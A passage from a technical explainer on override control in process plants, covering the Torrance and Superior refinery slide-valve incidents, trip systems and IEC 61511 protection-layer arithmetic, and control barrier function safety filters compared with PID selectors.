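The instruments gave the operators little warning. The pressure-drop instrument on the leaking valve couldn't show negative values. It read zero for about a third of the time between the start of the shutdown and the explosion, which could have meant either balanced pressures or a strong reverse pressure. The reactor's level instrument couldn't detect catalyst less than 45 feet above the valve. Both instruments were designed for catalyst that gas keeps loose enough to behave like a liquid, but catalyst can settle within minutes when it stops circulating. Three instruments of the same type with a median selector would have had the same problem.

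### A closed valve that did not seal

The automatic protection at Torrance was a shutdown sequence rather than an override, but it depended on the same kind of valve. The CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how vibration in an expander caused the control system to put the cracking unit into standby. The system stopped the oil feed, closed both slide valves and injected steam into the reactor.

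The valve below the reactor moved to its closed position, but abrasive catalyst had worn away about 16 square inches of its internal parts over six years. Catalyst drained through within minutes instead of piling up on top of the valve and forming a barrier, as it should have.

The refinery had tested this valve by partly closing it while the unit was running, which showed that the valve moved but not that it could seal. At Superior, an employee said that similar wear had no noticeable effect on control during normal operation, probably because a controller can compensate for a worn valve by closing it a little further. Even a new slide valve leaks, because its parts need clearances of around 0.04 to 0.06 inches to move freely at high temperatures. An override can guarantee only the command to close, although Lipták writes in Control Global that overrides can "guarantee valve closure".

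A stuck valve is easier to detect than a leaking one. When a valve sticks, the override's command moves steadily toward its extreme while the valve position and the flow stay the same, so an alarm can compare the command with either measurement. Finding a leak takes an inspection or a measurement on the far side of the closed valve. The CSB notes that some cracking units have a second slide valve in series, which closes only in standby mode.

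Operators may have little time to respond when a valve fails. Engineers at another refinery calculated that if the valve below the reactor failed to close, the catalyst above it would typically drain and the pressures equalise in 90 to 240 seconds. At Superior, according to the CSB, a field operator went to close the valve by hand about 17 minutes after the control room had sent the command to close it. The catalyst level was already falling, and 11 minutes later the instrument showed none left in the reactor.

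### Limits that nobody measured

With the catalyst gone at Torrance, only the steam pressure in the reactor stopped hydrocarbons in the main column from flowing back toward the air side. Workers were trying to isolate the expander, but steam was escaping from an open pipe joint. To let them reach the joint safely, a supervisor had the main steam flow to the reactor cut from about 20,000 to 7,500 pounds an hour.

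This was well above the minimum of 2,000 pounds an hour in a 2012 procedure, but nobody had calculated whether that minimum was enough. The reactor pressure fell below the column pressure. Hydrocarbons flowed through the leaking valve to the electrostatic precipitator, a dust collector that sparks in normal operation, and exploded there.

For three conditions that mattered, the refinery relied on an indirect measurement.

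| Condition that mattered | What the refinery measured | Why it was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst on top of the closed valve | Valve position | The valve was closed but leaked |
| Reactor pressure above column pressure | Steam flow | The column pressure was about twice as high as in 2012 |
| No flammable gas in the precipitator | Carbon monoxide | The unit was too cool to burn hydrocarbons and produce carbon monoxide |

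The column pressure had doubled because a worn heat exchanger was leaking light hydrocarbons into a hot stream, where they vaporised. An override on steam flow would not have detected the rise, even with a perfect flow meter. The CSB suggests measuring the pressure difference itself, having the control system adjust the steam to maintain it, and shutting the unit down if it falls too low.

The refinery's new owner later changed the precipitator's logic so that it switches off when the main air blower stops, according to a CSB summary of the owner's response. The shutdown therefore doesn't depend on detecting hydrocarbons first. But it may not remove every ignition source in time. The CSB found industry references indicating that ignition sources can remain in a precipitator for hours after it is switched off.

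The CSB's *Factual Investigative Update* on Superior says that both refineries' hazard analyses had already included slide valve failure scenarios, but that the safeguards listed in them were ineffective.

### Overrides that act too late or in the wrong direction

Dead time is the delay before a change in the input starts to affect the measured variable. If the variable can cross its back-off in less than the dead time, an override that takes over only at its setpoint will always act too late. The operator will see the variable pass its limit even though the override took over correctly.

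More back-off helps, and so does acting on a prediction. Morgan and McMillan, in Control, suggest subtracting an old measurement from the current one to find the rate of change, then projecting it forward. If the tank's level was 27% a minute ago and is 24% now, it is falling by three points a minute and will reach 15% in three minutes. An override that uses the predicted 15% would take over immediately instead of waiting for the tank to reach that level. But the projection also magnifies noise. In this example, a one-point error in the measured change becomes a three-point error in the projected change. Morgan and McMillan present the method as a future possibility and give no test results.

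An override can also move its input the wrong way if the input's effect changes sign, which Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad assume doesn't happen. For example, suppose an override opens a furnace's air damper to keep the temperature below a limit. If the furnace already has more air than it needs, extra air cools it. If it has too little, extra air burns the leftover fuel and makes the furnace hotter. The override then opens the damper further, and the temperature keeps rising until there is enough air to burn all the fuel. Cross-limiting the air and fuel prevents this.

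### Manual mode, bypasses and selector order

If someone leaves the tank's level override in manual at 100%, the pump runs normally but the protection is gone, just as it is when the level transmitter sticks at 100%. A maintenance bypass that a technician forgets to remove has the same effect. An alarm can show that an override is not in automatic, and an expiry time on a bypass forces someone to decide whether it is still necessary.

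At Torrance, a temporary exception outlasted the conditions that had made it acceptable. The 2012 procedure, an approved departure from the refinery's rules for isolating equipment, had worked that year with the catalyst barrier in place. In 2015 a manager asked five colleagues individually to approve it, and according to the CSB, none of them considered whether the unit was in the same condition as in 2012. On the morning of the explosion, another manager asked in meeting notes whether the leaking valve invalidated the procedure, but the work went ahead.

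Selectors in the wrong order also go unnoticed during normal operation, as Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad's two pipe simulations showed. When two limits conflict, the override appears to the operator to be working smoothly, but it is holding the less important limit. Engineers can find this mistake by simulating each possible conflict between two limits. These tests may also expose chattering, or a tracking fault like the one that collapsed the pump's speed in five scans.

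### Protecting one variable at the expense of another

While the level override protects the tank, nothing holds the flow at its setpoint. If the pump feeds a furnace, the lower flow may let the furnace tubes overheat. The operator would see a steady tank level and a rising tube temperature. The tubes need their own override, acting on a different input such as the furnace's fuel flow.

A similar conflict arose at Superior, although an operator was managing the pressures there. The staff knew that hydrocarbons had flowed from the column to the air side at Torrance, but they didn't recognise that air could flow the other way. The operator kept hydrocarbons out of the regenerator by holding the column pressure well below the regenerator pressure, but this drove air toward the column.

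If the valve between the regenerator and the column leaks, a pressure difference in either direction lets gas through, so adjusting the column pressure alone couldn't reliably prevent both flows. Honeywell UOP, which licensed the design, recommends using a second input, the steam to the reactor. The reactor lies between the regenerator and the column, so if its pressure is higher than both, only steam can flow to either side. The refinery's own procedure was instead to keep the regenerator at a higher pressure than the reactor.

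Lipták describes overrides for startups and shutdowns, such as one that reduces the steam to a distillation column when the liquid level at its base is low. This is harder in a cracking unit. UOP told the CSB that the steam barrier is difficult to automate because changing the pressures too quickly can carry catalyst out of the vessels. At least one refinery has automated part of the job with a control system that keeps the column pressure below the reactor pressure. The Superior refinery planned a separate trip system for its rebuilt unit that would move the unit to a safer mode if the flow was at risk of reversing.

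## Why does a plant need a separate trip system behind the override?

An override acts through the same pump or valve as the primary controller and usually runs on the same computer, so one fault can disable both. The trip system has its own sensor, logic and way of stopping the process, so it can still act when the control system has failed.

### The layers in order

The table adds an alarm and a trip to the tank example, with invented settings. The override here is the version with an integral term, which holds the level at 20%.

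| Layer | In the tank example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Holds the flow at its setpoint | Normal production |
| Override | Slows the pump to hold the level at 20% | Responds to a limit that the primary controller ignores |
| Alarm and operator | Alarm sounds at 15% | Can deal with causes outside the controllers' reach |
| Trip system | Cuts the power to the pump motor at 10% | Works when the control system has failed |
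| Relief device | Opens if the tank's pressure gets too high | Needs no sensor, electricity or software |

ISA (2018), the professional society for automation engineers, considers effective process control the most important layer, because a plant has few incidents while it stays within its normal boundaries. The alarm alerts an operator to disturbances that the controllers can't handle. The operator might then start a spare feed pump or reopen a valve that someone closed upstream.

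Operators need time to respond to an alarm. If the level falls by 6 points a minute, the operator has 50 seconds between the alarm at 15% and the trip at 10%, which is hardly enough to find the cause. If it falls by half a point a minute, the operator has ten minutes. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's safety regulator, questions whether an operator counts as a separate layer of protection when the alarm depends on the control system's sensor or the response uses another layer's valve.

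The trip system does nothing until the process leaves its normal range. Control Global's *The evolution of plant automation* notes that engineers often configure control systems to keep the plant running after detecting a fault. They usually design trip systems so that a lost signal or power failure stops the pump. The trip also needs its own way to stop the pump. British guidance written after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, rules out relying on another layer's valves or pumps to stop a tank overflow. In the tank example, the trip therefore cuts the motor's power instead of sending a zero-speed command to the drive that the override uses.

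A relief valve is simpler still, with a spring that holds it shut until the pressure in the vessel pushes it open. It can't protect the pump when the liquid level is too low, so the trip is the last layer that can.

### Why the trip point lies beyond the override setpoint

Instrumentation Tools' *Override Control Functions* recommends backing up a pump's level override with a switch that stops the motor, in case someone has tuned the override badly or the low-select fails. The override should act at a higher liquid level than the switch.

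A trip set at a tank level of 25% would stop the pump before the level fell to the override's setpoint of 20%. A trip at 19% could also stop the pump too early, because the level normally dips below the setpoint while the override is taking over. Suppose the level can dip by 3 points and each of the two level sensors can be wrong by 1 point. The trip system's sensor may then read as low as 15% while the override is working properly, so the trip must be set below 15%.

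The trip must also act early enough to prevent damage. Suppose the pump is damaged if the tank level falls below 5%, and the level can fall by 2 points in the 20 seconds the pump takes to stop. With another point allowed for sensor error, the trip must be set at 8% or higher. A trip at 10% satisfies both requirements. If no trip level could both protect the pump and allow normal operation, the engineer would need a bigger tank, a faster stop or a better-tuned override.

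Some plants give the override time to work before the trip acts. On the Kenexis podcast, Ed Marszal, who has worked on the ISA's trip system committee since 1994, gives the example of a furnace with liquid flowing through tubes in its firebox. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. When the flow is low, an override cuts the fuel to "minimum fire", which keeps a small flame alight without endangering the tubes. The tubes can take anywhere from minutes to days to fail, so some operators delay the trip.

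### How IEC 61511 treats ordinary control equipment

IEC 61511 is the international standard for trip systems in the process industries. The set IEC (2026) currently sells contains the 2016 edition of the main part, with a 2017 amendment. The standard deals with risk in terms of protection layers. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can stop a sequence of events from causing harm, regardless of what started it or what the other layers do.

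Each layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when the plant needs it. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD, so a layer that fails one time in ten reduces the risk by a factor of 10. For a simple dormant device,

PFD ≈ λ · T/2

where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between tests, because a hidden failure lasts half a test interval on average. With 0.02 hidden failures a year, a yearly test gives a PFD of 0.01, but a test every five years gives 0.05.

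Safety integrity levels (SILs) classify trip functions by risk reduction factor. SIL 1 covers factors from 10 to 100, SIL 2 from 100 to 1,000, SIL 3 from 1,000 to 10,000 and SIL 4 from 10,000 to 100,000. If an analysis shows that a function needs a factor above 10,000, the standard requires the designers to reconsider the process and its other protection.

Overrides normally belong to what IEC 61511 calls the basic process control system. Engineers don't have to build this system to the standard's requirements, so the 2016 edition limits how much an analysis may rely on it.

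| Clause | Rule for ordinary control equipment |
|---|---|
| 8.2.2 | Analysts may not assume that it starts a dangerous event less often than once in 100,000 hours |
| 9.3.2 and 9.3.3 | A protection layer in it may claim a risk reduction of at most 10, unless the plant builds and manages it to the standard |
| 9.3.4 | Analysts may count one such layer if the control system itself starts the event, and two if something else does |
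| 9.3.5 | Each layer must be separate enough from the initiating failure, and from the other layer, to deliver the risk reduction claimed |
| 11.2.10 | The trip system may not share a device whose failure could both start the event and disable the trip, unless an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable |

The limit in clause 8.2.2 works out at about one failure in 11 years, which most companies round to one in ten years. In another episode of the Kenexis podcast, Marszal concedes that the figure is pessimistic, since a small plant with 100 control loops would then have ten dangerous failures a year. Human error partly justifies it, because people leave loops in manual and change them without the formal review that a trip system gets.

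Clause 9.3.5 is open to interpretation on whether layers can share a processor. Marszal accepts two layers that do if they have separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves. For example, if the processor has a 0.001 chance of being unavailable when needed, two layers with a PFD of 0.1 each fail together with a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.011. The risk reduction is about 90, close to the 100 claimed. With three layers, it would be about 500 instead of 1,000, which is why Marszal supports the limit of two.

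The guidance in Part 2 of the standard is stricter when a control loop starts the event. In its example of a failed flow loop, the protective layer has its own pressure transmitter, processor and vent valve. A standby processor doesn't count as a separate one, because it shares parts and software with the main processor and takes over only if the system detects the fault.

### A calculation for a furnace

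A layer-of-protection analysis multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the PFD of each layer. Take Marszal's furnace, and suppose that its flow control loop fails dangerously once in ten years, the minimum-fire override has a PFD of 0.1 and the low-flow trip has a PFD of 0.01. If all three have separate flow transmitters, the tubes burst with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

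or once in 10,000 years. Suppose that this is also the company's target.

If the override uses the flow controller's transmitter, it fails whenever that transmitter causes the low flow. When the transmitter sticks at a high reading, the controller closes the feed valve to bring the flow down, but the override gets the same high reading and leaves the fuel on full.

Suppose that the transmitter causes half of the dangerous loop failures and the feed valve causes the other half. Ignoring the computer is reasonable here, because industry experience cited in *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple BPCS Failure* puts its failure rate at least two orders of magnitude lower. The frequency of events that get past the override is then

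0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.055 per year

compared with 0.01 when the transmitters are separate. The override's risk reduction has dropped from 10 to 1.8.

| Arrangement | Burst tubes per year | Once in |
|---|---|---|
| Separate transmitters for controller, override and trip | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Controller and override share a transmitter | 0.00055 | 1,800 years |
| The same, with no credit for the override | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
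| All three share a transmitter | 0.05 | 20 years |

A standard analysis would use the third row, because it counts only independent layers. AIChE's *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) recommends a fault tree, which models shared components explicitly, when this simplification gives unrealistic results. The second row is effectively a very small fault tree. It gives the override a little credit, but not enough to reach the target. Without credit for the override, the trip would need a PFD of 0.001 to reach the target. That would move it from SIL 1 to SIL 2 and probably require more sensors, a second fuel valve and more testing.

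The last row shows why clause 11.2.10 matters. In that case, a stuck transmitter would start the event and disable both safeguards, so the trip would add almost no protection.

The furnace may also have an alarm for hot tubes, with its own temperature sensors. If the operator has time to respond, the analyst can count the alarm instead of the override, which brings the result back to 0.0001. The analyst can't count both, because a control loop started the event and the alarm also runs through the control system.

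If the feed pump fails instead, and someone starts and stops that pump with a switch in the field, the control system didn't cause the event, so both layers can count. With one pump failure in ten years, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year. The override shares the flow controller's transmitter, but that doesn't matter here because the transmitter is working.

### Should an override count at all?

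Refiners have disagreed about this for the override on a cracking unit's slide valves, the safeguard that the Superior refinery's risk study relied on. In *Question 77*, a set of answers from an industry panel, Meyers of Western Refining reported that every cracking unit in the panel members' companies had such an override. Meyers wrote that it can't meet the strict definition of independence because it shares the low-select with the normal controllers, and a change to that logic could disable it. But Meyers thought a probability of failure on demand of 0.01 was achievable with separate pressure taps, transmitters that fail low, separate cables and well-maintained valves, and that an analysis could count the override as reducing the frequency of the event.

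Mike Teders of Valero, on the same panel, thought the override was effective process control, but he would not count it in an analysis that included loss of the control system. Valero was developing a separate shutdown system that would close the slide valves when the same pressure difference became too low.

Meyers used the 2003 edition of the standard. Under the 2016 edition, a plant can't claim a PFD below 0.1 for an override on ordinary control equipment, however good its transmitters are. Marszal would allow a claim of 0.1 for minimum fire, provided that the plant documents the function, tests it, controls changes to it and prevents tampering.

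The furnace calculation suggests that much of the disagreement is about which event to consider. An override with a working sensor and valve protects against a failed feed pump, so leaving it out overstates the risk. But it gives no protection if the control computer fails or the valve it shares with the primary controller sticks. An analysis that gives the override the same credit for every event will be wrong for some events. Chambers, of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, points to a worksheet in the British edition of the standard that handles several initiating events together, which makes it easier to credit a layer for some events and not for others.

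Claiming credit for an override also creates work. Under the guidance in Part 2, putting a credited override in manual counts as a bypass, which needs approval and some other protection while it lasts. A plant that doesn't want to manage its override this way can claim no credit for it and specify a better trip.

### The cost of a trip

An override can be worth having even if it gets no credit for reducing risk, because it can prevent trips, which are expensive. After a furnace trip, operators have to purge the firebox of gas and go through a lighting sequence. Marszal notes that the interruption can also spoil the product or force the plant to restart a reactor or distillation column.

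Some trips happen when nothing is wrong with the process. The consequences of these false trips include lost production, stress on equipment, hazards during the restart and a loss of confidence in the trip system, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. Adding sensors can make false trips more common. If each sensor gives a false signal once in 20 years and either of two sensors can trip the plant, false trips will occur about once in ten years. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree largely solves this. If a tenth of the false signals come from causes that affect all the sensors together, the plant will then have a false trip about once in 200 years. An override can reduce the number of genuine trips, but it can't prevent false ones.

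Restarts are dangerous in themselves. The CSB's *Safety Digest* cites an industry estimate that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation. The estimate comes from a 1992 survey of large property losses, so it is only a rough guide today. The CSB also cites a 2010 study, which found that half of the refining industry's process safety incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

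Suppose the furnace's feed falters twice a year and one restart in 10,000 leads to a serious accident. With only a trip, the furnace would shut down each time, and the restarts would cause 0.0002 accidents a year, twice the company's target for burst tubes. An override that kept the furnace lit nine times out of ten would reduce this to 0.00002.

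## Is a safety filter for a learned policy the same thing as a selector?

When the primary controller is a learned policy, engineers often put a safety filter behind it to check each proposed action. If the action could lead to a violation, the filter replaces it with the nearest allowed action. For a plant with one input, the filter is a selector, but with several inputs it does something a selector can't.

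### From a barrier function to a low-select

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, h, which measures the margin to a limit. It is positive while the state is inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a tank with a minimum level of 20%, h can be the level minus 20. The filter allows only inputs that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to its size. With α = 0.01 per second, a margin of 10 points may shrink by 0.1 points a second, and a margin of 1 point by 0.01. A margin that shrinks this way never falls below zero. To count as a control barrier function, h must leave at least one input that satisfies the condition in every safe state.

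According to Lyu, Krstic and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Override Control under High-Relative-Degree Nonovershooting Constraints*, Wieland and Allgöwer introduced the idea in 2007 in a form that never let the margin shrink at all. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, helped to establish the looser condition and built it into controllers that solve a small optimisation problem in real time. In a filter, the problem is to find the allowed input closest to the policy's proposal, u₀:

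minimise (u − u₀)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

In the models that these filters use, the input has a linear effect on the margin, so dh/dt = a + b · u, where a and b depend on the state. If raising the input reduces the margin, b is negative and the condition becomes an upper bound:

u ≤ U, where U = (a + α · h) / |b|

When u₀ is below U, the closest allowed input is u₀ itself. Otherwise it is U. The filter's output is therefore

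u = min(u₀, U)

which is a low-select. If raising the input increases the margin, the same steps give a lower bound and a high-select. For a lower limit, b has the same sign as the process gain, and for an upper limit it has the opposite sign, so the result agrees with the rule for choosing a PID override's selector.

### The filter as a level override

In the tank, suppose that the level rises by 0.005 points a second for each percentage point by which the inflow exceeds the pump speed. Let y be the level and q the inflow, expressed as the pump speed that would match it. Then dh/dt = 0.005 · (q − u), and with α = 0.01 the bound is

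U = q + 2 · (y − 20)

This is a proportional level override with a gain of 2, a setpoint of 20% and a bias equal to the inflow. An ordinary proportional override has a fixed bias, so it matches the filter at only one inflow. Adding an integral term removes the need for a flow meter. It adjusts the bias until the level settles at its setpoint, where the bias equals the inflow, but the level can cross the limit in the meantime.

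The table compares the three overrides when the inflow suddenly drops from 60% to 40%. The level starts at 30%, and the flow controller keeps its output at a pump speed of 60%. The third override has external reset feedback, which has settled its bias at 60%.

| Level override | Level after 100 s | Level after 200 s | Lowest level | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, bias equal to the inflow | 23.7% | 21.4% | 20% | 20% |
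| Proportional, bias fixed at 60% | 20% | 13.7% | 10% | 10% |
| Proportional and integral, T = 100 s | 20% | 14.7% | 14.5% | 20% |

The filter starts to slow the pump as soon as the inflow drops, while the level is still ten points above the limit. The override with an integral term takes over exactly at 20%, but the level still dips to 14.5%, so a hard limit would need 5.5 points of back-off.

The filter's advantage comes from the inflow measurement. If the flow meter reads 10 points too high, the level settles at 15%. An error in the constant 0.005 matters much less because it only changes the effective value of α, and the bound is still the inflow plus a positive multiple of the margin.

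If a plant has no flow meter, the filter can be designed for the worst-case inflow. The proportional override in the first tank example, whose command was four times the level, is a barrier filter for a limit of 0%, designed for zero inflow. Any real inflow only slows the fall in level. If the pump follows its command promptly, the override keeps the tank from running empty whatever the primary controller's output.

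*When are safety filters safe?* (2025) describes higher values of α as less restrictive but "more myopic". For the tank, doubling α would let the pump run at 60% until the level fell to 25%, but the pump would then have to slow down twice as fast at first.

### Optimal only from moment to moment

Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, uses an even simpler system, in which the input is the speed of a point x that must not go above zero. Here h = −x, and with α = 1 the filter is

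u = min{u₀, −x}

Suppose the policy always proposes a speed of 2 and x starts at −5. The filter passes the proposal for 1.5 seconds, until x reaches −2. After that, the point slows down as it approaches zero and never reaches it.

Krstic's criticism is that this filter is "myopically optimal". At each instant it changes the proposal as little as the barrier condition allows, but it doesn't minimise any sensible cost over the whole future. The remedy is to multiply the correction by two or more. Doubling it gives

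u = min{u₀, −u₀ − 2x}

| Position x | Proposed speed | Standard filter | Doubled correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

With the doubled correction, the point stops at −1 instead of creeping up to the limit. In general it stops at −u₀/2, so the harder the policy pushes, the farther from the limit the point stops.

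Krstic proves that the doubled filter is optimal over an infinite time for a reward that counts the margin and subtracts a penalty for departing from the proposed command. However, Krstic started from the control law and derived a reward that it maximises, so the proof does not show that the filter is optimal for a plant with a different reward, such as one that earns most at its limit. Krstic accepts that these filters give up some "alertness", meaning closeness to the proposed command.

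The doubled filter is also no longer an ordinary selector, because the override's command now depends on the proposal it is meant to limit. If a faulty policy proposed a speed of 100 at x = −1, the standard filter would output 1, but the doubled filter would output −98 and drive the point back toward −50. That could be dangerous if there were a second limit on that side.

Even the standard filter enforces only the limit that its barrier function describes. In another of Krstic's examples, the policy's proposed command is u₀ = x³. When x is below zero, this command always points away from the limit, so the filter never intervenes. Starting from −1, x goes to minus infinity within half a second.

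### Lyu and Krstic's adaptive override

Lyu and colleagues describe a safety filter in terms a process engineer would recognise, as an override controller that calculates a command that is just safe enough and an override mechanism that decides when to use it. Their limit is a minimum, so the solution is a high-select, which takes the higher of the override's command and the primary controller's. The override is "switched on" when the primary controller's command is less safe than the override's. In some earlier filters, it switched on when the state entered a fixed zone near the limit. Comparing commands avoids a jump at the hand-over, as it does with two PID loops.

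One of the two complications the paper deals with is that the input may affect the limited variable only through several integrations. A car's accelerator changes the car's speed, which then changes its distance from an obstacle. At any instant, the rate at which the distance shrinks depends on the speed and not on the accelerator, so the simple barrier condition does not bound the input.

The solution is to stack one margin on another. Let d be the distance to a wall, v the approach speed and u the acceleration toward the wall. The condition on the distance is v ≤ c₁ · d, which defines a second margin, c₁ · d − v. The acceleration does affect this margin directly. Requiring it to shrink no faster than in proportion to itself, with constant c₂, gives

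u ≤ c₁c₂ · d − (c₁ + c₂) · v

With both constants equal to 1, a car 10 metres from the wall and approaching at 4 metres per second may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. At 5 metres and the same speed, it must brake at 3 metres per second squared at least. Since the speed v is the rate at which the distance d falls, this bound is a proportional override with a derivative term, like those on McMillan's batch reactor.

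The guarantee holds only if both margins are positive at the start. If a car is 5 metres away and approaching at 8 metres per second, the second margin is already negative. Lyu and colleagues choose constants large enough for the starting state. In this example, that requires c₁ of at least 1.6 and harder braking.

The model may also contain unknown constants. An override controller can use estimates of these constants and correct the estimates from measurements while it runs. The variable may then cross its limit by an amount that depends on the initial estimation error, but the possible violation shrinks over time. Engineers can reduce the largest possible violation by raising the controller's gains.

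One of their simulations exposed a fault in the scheme. The primary controller's target was 0.5, below the minimum of 1.5, and the estimator ran only while the override was selected. A poor initial estimate made the override's command even less safe than the primary controller's, so the high-select kept passing the primary controller's command. As a result, the estimate was never updated and the system kept violating its limit.

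An idle PID override with an uncorrected integral term fails similarly, because its command is wrong when the override is needed. The remedy is also similar. Lyu and colleagues designed another estimator that learns from the plant's behaviour no matter which controller is in charge, and in simulation it recovered from the same kind of poor start. They did not test either version on real equipment.

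### Several inputs

A selector changes one input, but when several inputs affect a limit, a barrier filter makes the smallest combined change to them, called a projection. It removes just enough of the part of the proposed action that pushes toward the limit and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose two pumps draw from the tank, and the second moves twice as much liquid per percentage point of speed. At some moment the barrier condition is u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 110, and the policy proposes speeds of 60% and 40%, which makes u₁ + 2u₂ equal to 140.

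| Response | Pump 1 (%) | Pump 2 (%) | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selector on pump 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Selector on pump 2 | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Projection | 54 | 28 | 13.4 |

The projection slows both pumps, but it slows the more effective one twice as much. The engineer can change this split by giving the inputs different weights in the objective that the filter minimizes. If changes to pump 1 have a much larger weight than changes to pump 2, the filter leaves pump 1 almost alone and behaves like a selector on pump 2. Pairing a limit with one input, as process engineers do, amounts to choosing extreme weights.

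Projection can leave the system stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that a filter can destroy the primary controller's stability and add unwanted resting points, some of which attract the system. For example, if a round obstacle stands exactly between a robot and its target, the policy commands the robot to drive straight ahead. The filter removes the forward motion, and the command has no sideways motion, so the robot stops safely in front of the obstacle and never reaches the target.

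Selectors handle plants with many inputs more locally. In Skogestad's plant that separates gas and liquid from a well, the valves and compressors have their own low-selects, fed by controllers immediately upstream and downstream. When the second compressor reaches its maximum speed, a pressure controller cuts the liquid feed to the unit before it. Liquid then backs up until a level controller reduces the flow from the well. The gas and liquid held between the units delay this response. A projection could reduce the well flow at once, but it would need a model that covers all the units.

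### Several limits at once

Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show that any number of limits on one input reduce to two numbers, the largest lower bound and the smallest upper bound. An allowed input exists only if the first doesn't exceed the second. The filter then passes the proposed input if it lies between the two bounds, and otherwise substitutes the nearer bound. This is the middle-value rule from Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad's theorems, except that the filter's bounds apply at every moment, whereas the bounds in those theorems describe a process that has settled.

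With several inputs, applying the limits one at a time may not give the closest safe action. Suppose that pump 1 in the example also has a limit of 50%. Reducing it from 60 to 50% and then projecting onto the shared limit gives speeds of 46 and 32%, but the closest allowed pair is 50 and 30%. The filter has to solve for both limits together because the first correction changes how much of the second is needed.

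Mousavi and colleagues prove that separate clamps are guaranteed to give the right answer only if the limits act in directions that are perpendicular under the cost function. If the directions are independent, an engineer can always choose a cost function that makes them perpendicular. The filter then needs no optimiser, but the "closest" action is closest by a measure chosen partly for convenience.

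They tried this on a simulated aircraft with two inputs, the ailerons and the rudder, and limits on roll rate, sideslip and sideways load. The sideslip and load limits acted in the same direction, so two clamps could enforce all three. A filter that covered only roll rate and sideslip let the load reach 0.00975 g, above its limit of 0.008 g. With all three limits in the filter, the load peaked at 0.00771 g.

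In general, the filter's output depends on which limits are active, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of limits. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for each combination. The filter keeps using one formula until a quick check shows that the active limits have changed. In an aircraft simulation, it had to search for a new combination at only 8 of 3,000 time steps. Avoiding an optimiser matters in aircraft because engineers would have to certify the optimiser for every flight condition. It also matters when a policy trains in many simulations at once, because solving an optimisation problem for every action would take too long.

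Filters and selectors also differ when the limits conflict. A chain of selectors always produces an output, and the last selector determines which limit holds. The filter's optimisation problem has no solution in this case, so designers usually let the filter break a limit at a penalty. The outcome then depends on the size of the penalties instead of on a fixed ranking.

### What the filter has to know

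A PID override needs a measurement of the limited variable, the direction of the input's effect on it, and some tuning. A barrier filter needs a and b, which require a model of how the margin changes and a measurement or estimate of every variable in that model. For the tank, this meant one constant and a flow meter. For a robot, it means the full equations of motion, and for a power converter, the full circuit equations. The filter also needs a function h that leaves a safe input available everywhere inside the limits, and finding one is often the hardest part of the design.

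*Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler, 2024) reports another obstacle, which is that industrial companies often don't adopt safety filters because the filters may alter a carefully tuned controller during normal operation. The paper's filter never changes the existing controller's command inside a defined region, and it brings the system back to that region in a finite time. A computer searches for suitable barrier functions, but the system's equations must be polynomials in the state. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated power converter. A PID override can also interfere in normal operation, as the jet engine's temperature controller did, but it is easier to remove because it is a separate loop.

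### Barrier functions as an anti-windup method

Control theorists have also applied barrier functions to windup. Lavretsky (2025), in *Integrator Anti-Windup Design for Servo-Controllers with Position Constraints*, treats the controller's own command as the variable with a limit. The method adds the smallest correction to the integral term that keeps the command from approaching its limit too fast. If the command u is already above its maximum, the correction makes it return at the rate

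du/dt = α · (u_max − u)

Lavretsky's correction resembles back-calculation with a tracking time of 1/α. Back-calculation adds a term that pulls the command toward the limit, on top of whatever else is moving it. Lavretsky's correction also cancels those other movements, which requires a model of the plant. It is proven to keep the loop stable while the command is at its limit, provided that the plant is stable without control. Lavretsky's companion paper, *Servo-Controllers with Operational Constraints* (2025), extends the approach to limits on the plant's outputs.

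Lavretsky acknowledges that many older anti-windup methods lack a formal basis but have worked in numerous industrial systems, while the new method is supported only by theory and simulations of an aircraft. The new method also assumes fixed limits on the command. But an idle override controller has to follow a selected command that keeps changing, so the proof would have to be extended to cover a selector scheme.

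## What must hold for an override to bound any policy at all?

An override keeps a system within its limits, whatever the policy proposes, if the system starts in an invariant safe set and the override replaces every action that would take it out of that set with one that keeps it there. An invariant safe set is a set of states within the limits, from each of which at least one available action keeps the system in the set. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it holds even if the policy has millions of parameters that nobody can interpret.

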